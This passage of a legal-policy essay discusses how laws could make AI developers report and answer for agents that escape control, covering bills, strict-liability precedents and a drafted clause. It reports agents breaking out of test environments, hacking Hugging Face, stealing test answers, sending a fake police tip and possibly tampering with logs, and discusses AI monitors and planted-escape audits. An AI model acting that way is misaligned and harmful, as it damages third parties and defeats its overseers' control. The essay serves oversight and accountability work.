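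A list of dangerous models would also work badly here, because an agent's danger depends on the tools, passwords and safety filters it has at the time, whereas anthrax is dangerous wherever it is kept. The European rules on modified organisms are a better guide, because their risk classes apply to the activity. Testing a model's hacking skills with its filters off could go in the highest class, and using the same model to summarise documents could go in the lowest.

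The developer is clearly the keeper when it tests its own agents. After release, one company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a customer may use it, and each could say another was responsible, as the defendants did at Pirbright. A laboratory's licence settles in advance who is responsible. An AI statute would have to name who must report. Naming only the developer could delay the report, because the customer may see the misbehaviour first.

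Agents are easier to trace than viruses because a developer can log every command they give. Spratt had to reconstruct the Pirbright escape from drains and DNA, whereas Hugging Face's chief executive could say how many actions the agents had taken. But OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before July, so at least part of the problem was that nobody read the signs correctly in time. Agents may also tamper with the logs to cover their tracks. The lesson of the light at Three Mile Island applies to the end of an escape as well as the beginning. A log showing that the developer ordered its agents to shut down does not prove that they stopped, especially if they have started programs on other people's machines.

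## Drafting a duty triggered by loss of control

A drafter cannot simply copy the rules on escaped pathogens and chemicals, and so has to choose a triggering event, a responsible person, a fault element, a defence and a consequence. Three proposals from 2026 contain wording that a drafter could borrow, but all three apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Three proposals with a harm trigger

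On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main American hacking statute. That statute now requires an intention that nobody at OpenAI seems to have had in July. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but it did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence.

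Accounts of the bill's progress differ. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced it, while *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright dated 9 November, says that they announced it and that Congress has not passed it. Congress was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

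Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability in tort, much like Weil's proposal, but nobody would need to persuade a judge that AI is abnormally dangerous.

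Slabe proposes a crime instead, modelled on Britain's *failure-to-prevent offences*. Under these, a company is guilty when somebody acting for it commits a specified crime, unless it proves that it had reasonable precautions in place. Parliament created the first for bribery in 2010, then added tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under section 199, the prosecutor must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, but need not prove that any manager knew.

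An AI agent cannot commit fraud or any other crime, so Slabe replaces the underlying crime with harm. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a test like OpenAI's would count. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe also drops the requirement of an intended benefit. This is sensible because OpenAI would say it did not benefit from agents stealing the test answers.

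| Proposal | What must happen first | Fault the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Effect of replacing harm with an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Hacking damage or loss | Knowledge and recklessness | Operators would be liable for agents that got out and hacked nothing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | A hacking incident | Negligence about safeguards | The prosecutor would need to prove an escape and poor safeguards, but no break-in |
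| CLAIM Act draft | Harm to the person suing | None | Nobody would have a loss to claim for |
| Slabe's offence | Harm above a threshold | None, but the company may prove reasonable precautions | Many more incidents would qualify, and most cases would depend on the defence |

The CLAIM Act should keep its harm trigger. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the draft as a way for people harmed by AI to sue for damages, and a court cannot compensate someone who has lost nothing. A law requiring payment for the escape itself would be a different kind of law, closer to the charge on each escape calculated earlier.

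An event trigger suits Slabe's offence better than a harm threshold. He gives no figure for the threshold, but he wants a criminal court to decide whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took reasonable precautions in the recent cases, so the threshold would have to be low enough to cover break-ins that injured nobody. He chose harm partly so that prosecutors would not have to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of a crime such as hacking, and an escape trigger would avoid that problem just as well.

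### The event

Unauthorised entry into someone else's computer is the easiest trigger to defend politically, because most people already regard it as wrong. The owner can often confirm the entry, so proof does not depend entirely on the developer. But a law with this trigger would miss every escape that stopped short of a break-in, and it might miss misbehaviour through public channels. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police during testing, and sending a tip does not normally require hacking.

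A system's failure to obey could trigger the duty instead. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says the main concern behind the bill is AI that fails to respond to human intervention. This trigger fits the most frightening cases, but an agent can disobey only if someone has given it an order. In July, nobody may have ordered the agents to stop while they were working.

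The earliest event that could trigger the duty is a system going beyond its limits. This works only if the limits are clear. Anthropic's models entered three organisations from test environments that its staff had left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. If an agent's limits are whatever its computer system technically allows, those models may have crossed none. If the limits are what the staff intended, a court would have to reconstruct that intention from memory and emails. A written authorisation prepared before the system runs avoids both problems.

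A broader triggering event would produce too many reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would find problematic. If there were 20,000 incidents and each report took two hours to write, the reports would take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people. The companies could afford that, but a regulator would have to find the few important reports among the rest.

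### The responsible person

OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, set their task and ran them, so any sensible definition of the responsible person would have included it. Responsibility is less obvious when an agent is sold. Dickinson Wright lists a developer that trained the model, a vendor that turned it into a product, a business that gave the agent passwords and a task, and an employee who may have started it without telling the IT or legal department.

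The developer knows most about the model and can change it, and frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to know them all. But a developer may not see what a customer's agent is doing. The business that runs the agent can see this and can revoke its passwords, though a small business cannot test a frontier model. The AI Agent Accountability Act therefore sets separate rules for operators and developers, and a reporting duty could do the same.

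The definitions also need to cover companies that use their own systems. Otherwise, a developer testing an unreleased model could argue that it had not deployed anything. The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, prevents this. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill's definition of "developer" includes those who build a system for their own personal or commercial use, and a developer can also be a "deployer".

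A company may try to transfer its duty to report to its customers by contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Companies can reasonably agree on who pays for a mistake, but the statute should bar them from transferring the duty to report. Otherwise that duty might fall on a customer that has no access to the model's records.

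### Fault and strict criminal liability

Small differences in wording can change what a prosecutor has to prove. In MeriTalk's summary of the AI Agent Accountability Act, an operator must knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese summary by 葉 (2026), the operator must know that the agent *will* recklessly cause damage, which is much harder to prove. Both summaries also seem to make the agent the reckless party, although a program has no state of mind in law. Hawley's own description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer because it makes users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". A drafter should state that the recklessness must be the operator's.

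The bill's rule for developers is a form of negligence, since "reason to know" covers a company that should have known but did not. OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was measuring their hacking ability. Under the bill, a prosecution that now fails for lack of intention would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. At a Washington panel in October, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, participants warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. The bill avoids that assumption by basing liability on the developer's own conduct.

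A drafter could go further and require no fault at all. American courts accept this for some crimes, and Slabe relies on two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs. In United States v Dotterweich (1943), a company bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped some that did not match their labels. The Court upheld the conviction of its president, Joseph Dotterweich, although nobody had proved he knew about the shipments. The majority reasoned that customers cannot protect themselves from bad medicine, so Congress could put the risk on people with a responsible share in the business.

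In United States v Park (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had written to him about signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and the problem remained when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted, but the Court held him liable because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. It accepted that an officer who was powerless to do so would have a defence. It also said that officers in his position must look for violations as well as correct the ones they find, a duty that would be valuable in a law on AI escapes.

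These cases give less support for severe punishment. Park's fine was $250. Slabe explains that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and that it presumes a crime requires fault where the penalty and stigma are severe. In Staples v United States (1994), a man faced up to ten years in prison for having an unregistered machine gun, and the Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. The presumption applies to statutes that do not mention fault, so Congress could override it with clear words, but a judge would probably resist interpreting a law to impose a long prison sentence on a blameless person.

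Murphy says his bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". A drafter who wants the same penalty should require that the individual acted recklessly or knowingly. Slabe accepts strict liability for simpler failures, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

### A defence for careful companies

Slabe describes his offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The company holds the evidence, so it has to prove that it was careful. He allows this defence, rather than making the offence strict, because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the public condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express, and would discourage useful work. Transporting nuclear waste has a single purpose, so society loses little if strict liability deters some of it, whereas AI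 has an enormous range of uses.

Slabe's rule reverses the burden of proof, so a jury that cannot decide whether the defendant was careful must convict, whereas in an ordinary trial it would have to acquit. That is tolerable for a large company that faces a fine and has its own records and experts. It would be much harder to justify for an engineer facing prison, so prosecutors should still have to prove an individual's fault.

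The defence could also be too generous. According to *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026), leaders of prominent AI companies have said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not prevent agents from taking unauthorised actions. If they are right, a company could use the best safeguards available, lose control of its agents repeatedly and be acquitted every time. A court should therefore also ask whether a reasonable company would have run the test at all.

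Companies need to know in advance what will count as reasonable, and they could not learn this from Hilgendorf's proposed offence. The British government published guidance on the section 199 offence several months before it took effect in September 2025. Guidance on AI tests could require an independent check of the isolation, a shutdown procedure that the company has tried, and a named person who reads the alerts.

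### The consequence

A conviction lets a court impose measures that a damages award does not. Slabe points out that the court could order a company to withdraw a model or withhold a capability. It could also put the company on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision. But these measures come long after the escape, and while agents are still loose, the most urgent need is for somebody to stop them.

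Anthropic's draft federal bill, circulated in October, would leave forced shutdowns to the courts. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government could act before the disaster, which improves on the harm triggers in state law. However, it would first have to prove a risk of catastrophe in court, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. The statute should therefore require the developer to stop its own agents without waiting for an order.

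The White House has so far relied on warnings. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate delays, but did not specify the consequences. A company that receives such a warning cannot tell how quickly it must report, or to whom. Nine days earlier, the law professor Paul Ohm had told Hawley's hearing that no law obliged AI companies to report when somebody hacked their frontier models or a hostile power exploited them.

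Congress could also override a state's duty to report AI escapes, though a general endangerment offence might survive. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would displace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting but leave general law in place, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary. This is a good reason for states to draft the reporting duty and the offence so that each works without the other.

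### An illustrative clause

This wording is an illustration. The first draft is deliberately simple.

1. A loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot stop it.
2. A developer that discovers a loss of control must report it to the regulator within 24 hours.
3. A developer commits an offence if a loss of control occurs, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions to prevent it.

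Suppose an agent in a hacking test finds a gap in its test environment and reaches the internet. It enters no other system and stops when the test ends twenty minutes later. An engineer notices the connection in the logs after three days. The first draft of the clause probably does not apply, because the developer had a working off switch and could have used it if anybody had been watching. The developer would then benefit from its own inattention, so the clause should cover any system that the developer *does not* stop, even if it could have. But that wording would make the developer a criminal suspect over an incident that may have endangered nobody, so the offence should require danger, while the duty to report should not.

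The first draft covers the Hugging Face break-in more easily, but its deadline runs from discovery, and the date of discovery is in dispute. The deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion instead. A prosecutor might count each of the 700 agents as a separate loss of control, so the draft should treat connected events as one. It also does not require the developer to tell the victim.

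Suppose a bank hires the developer to send an agent across the open internet to attack the bank's own computers. The agent leaves the developer's network as planned, so it stays within its limits and the first draft rightly does not apply. But a developer could set limits so wide that no agent would ever break them. If the agent went on to enter the computers of the bank's payroll supplier, the developer should have to report the intrusion even if the agent's instructions allowed any means, because neither the bank nor the developer can give permission on the supplier's behalf.

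A revised clause could read:

1. A loss of control occurs when an AI system uses a computer, network or account outside its written authorisation, and the responsible company does not stop it at once, for whatever reason.
2. The responsible company must write the authorisation before the system runs. The authorisation cannot cover another person's computer unless the owner has agreed or has opened it to the public for that use.
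3. The responsible company is the developer while it trains, tests or uses the system itself, and otherwise the business that operates the system. No contract can transfer these duties.
4. The responsible company must monitor the system and keep records where the system cannot alter them.
5. When anyone working for the company has reason to suspect a loss of control, the company must stop the system immediately. Within 24 hours it must tell the regulator and the owner of any computer the system entered without permission. Connected events need only one report.
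6. A company that breaches subsection 2, 4 or 5 must pay a civil penalty, whether or not it was at fault.
7. A company commits an offence if a loss of control creates a significant risk of death, injury, disruption to an essential service or exposure of other people's confidential data, unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions.

Under this draft, the developer in the night-time escape would have to report within a day of the engineer noticing the connection. It would commit the offence only if the prosecutor could prove a significant risk, which would depend on what the agent could have done in twenty minutes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face and the owners of the four accounts on other services. Because the agents exposed confidential data, OpenAI would have had to prove what precautions it had taken, and the warning signs it missed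 would have counted against it. It would also have had to report the escapes of the preceding weeks as soon as anyone at the company had reason to suspect them.

The bank's exercise would need no report as long as the agent attacked only the bank. If the developer watched the agent enter the payroll supplier's network and let it continue, the words "for whatever reason" would apply. The developer could have stopped the agent, so this is not strictly a loss of control, but it would be absurd to excuse the developer from telling the supplier.

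"At once" is still vague, and agents act quickly. Hugging Face's chief executive counted 17,000 actions in four and a half days, or one every 23 seconds on average, so even a one-minute grace period would have allowed two or three actions. A regulator could set a shorter limit for hacking tests, which would in practice require an automatic shutdown, and a longer one for an office assistant that opens the wrong folder.

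### If companies stop looking or stop telling

Any duty triggered by an escape gives a company a reason not to notice escapes, as Ramakrishnan warns about liability in general. Subsection 4 makes monitoring compulsory, but a company could comply by using a bad monitor. The law also cannot simply require people to watch the AI systems. Painter of METR told the Senate hearing that agents work too fast and do too much for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Krishnan reports.

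A regulator could check those monitors by planting harmless escapes. If a company caught 18 of 20 planted escapes and reported 45 real ones, the true number would be around 50. This assumes that real escapes are as easy to spot as planted ones, which might not hold for a clever agent, but a company that caught only five of the 20 would clearly have inadequate monitoring. Staff may also know about escapes that no monitor recorded. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), about an earlier draft bill called the Great American AI Act, describes incident reporting combined with compulsory outside audits and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers.

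A company that notices an escape may still hide it for fear of prosecution. When the new management of Skansen, a small London refurbishment firm, discovered that a former director had paid bribes, it reported him to the police. Prosecutors charged the company with failing to prevent bribery, and in 2018 a jury convicted it, rejecting its defence that its procedures had been adequate. The company was dormant by then and the judge imposed no punishment, but the conviction may discourage other companies from reporting their own failures.

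The usual way to encourage companies to report an escape is to reduce the penalty for those that report promptly. Suppose the fine for a concealed escape is $100 million and the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the authorities will find out. Concealment then has an expected cost of $30 million, so a company that cares only about money will report only if reporting costs less than that. If the chance of discovery is 5%, reporting must cost less than $5 million. The chance may well be low, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own logs. If it is, the law must either remove almost the whole penalty for companies that report, or raise the chance of discovery through audits and whistleblowers.

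Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a more generous approach, in which companies receive immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Full immunity would go too far here. A company could run careless tests and protect itself by reporting each escape promptly, and the victims would lose their claims. A better bargain would be an eighth subsection:

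8. A company that reports promptly and fully does not commit the offence in subsection 7 unless it was reckless. A prosecutor may use the report against the company only to prove that it was false, but may use the company's ordinary records. This subsection does not affect anybody's claim for compensation.

The second sentence borrows from the Superfund rule on chemical releases but keeps the developer's logs available as evidence. Openness can help a company in other ways too. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has pointed to its published technical report in its response to the LASST lawsuit.

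### If the developer holds the proof or a careful company is convicted

Even an honest company controls what outsiders can learn. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the week of the attack. Under a statute, the regulator should choose the period. The Future of Life Institute (2026) would drop the requirement to prove fault because victims cannot see inside developers' laboratories. For a criminal offence, Slabe's reversed burden of proof solves much of the same problem while still allowing careful defendants to be acquitted. If records required by subsection 4 are missing, the court should also be allowed to presume that they would have counted against the defendant.

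Telling the owners of the other computers would also create evidence that the developer does not control, because those owners have their own logs. Good records can protect the developer too, since a company that can show what it checked before a test is much better placed to prove its precautions than one that relies on its engineers' memories. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability.

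Careful companies would still worry that a jury will judge any failed precaution to be unreasonable. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving a company's isolation measures before the most dangerous tests. A court would then presume that a company that followed the approved plan took reasonable precautions, unless it knew of a weakness it had not disclosed. When another company reports an escape, the regulator should suspend the approval until the developer has checked its own system for the same kind of weakness. Other developers would then benefit from the reports, and could no longer defend a known flaw by saying that everybody had it.

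Acquitting a careful company does not compensate a victim who has lost money, so the offence would work best alongside a strict compensation rule like the one in the CLAIM Act draft. The October panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers could charge more to a company whose agents often escaped, if they could see its reports.
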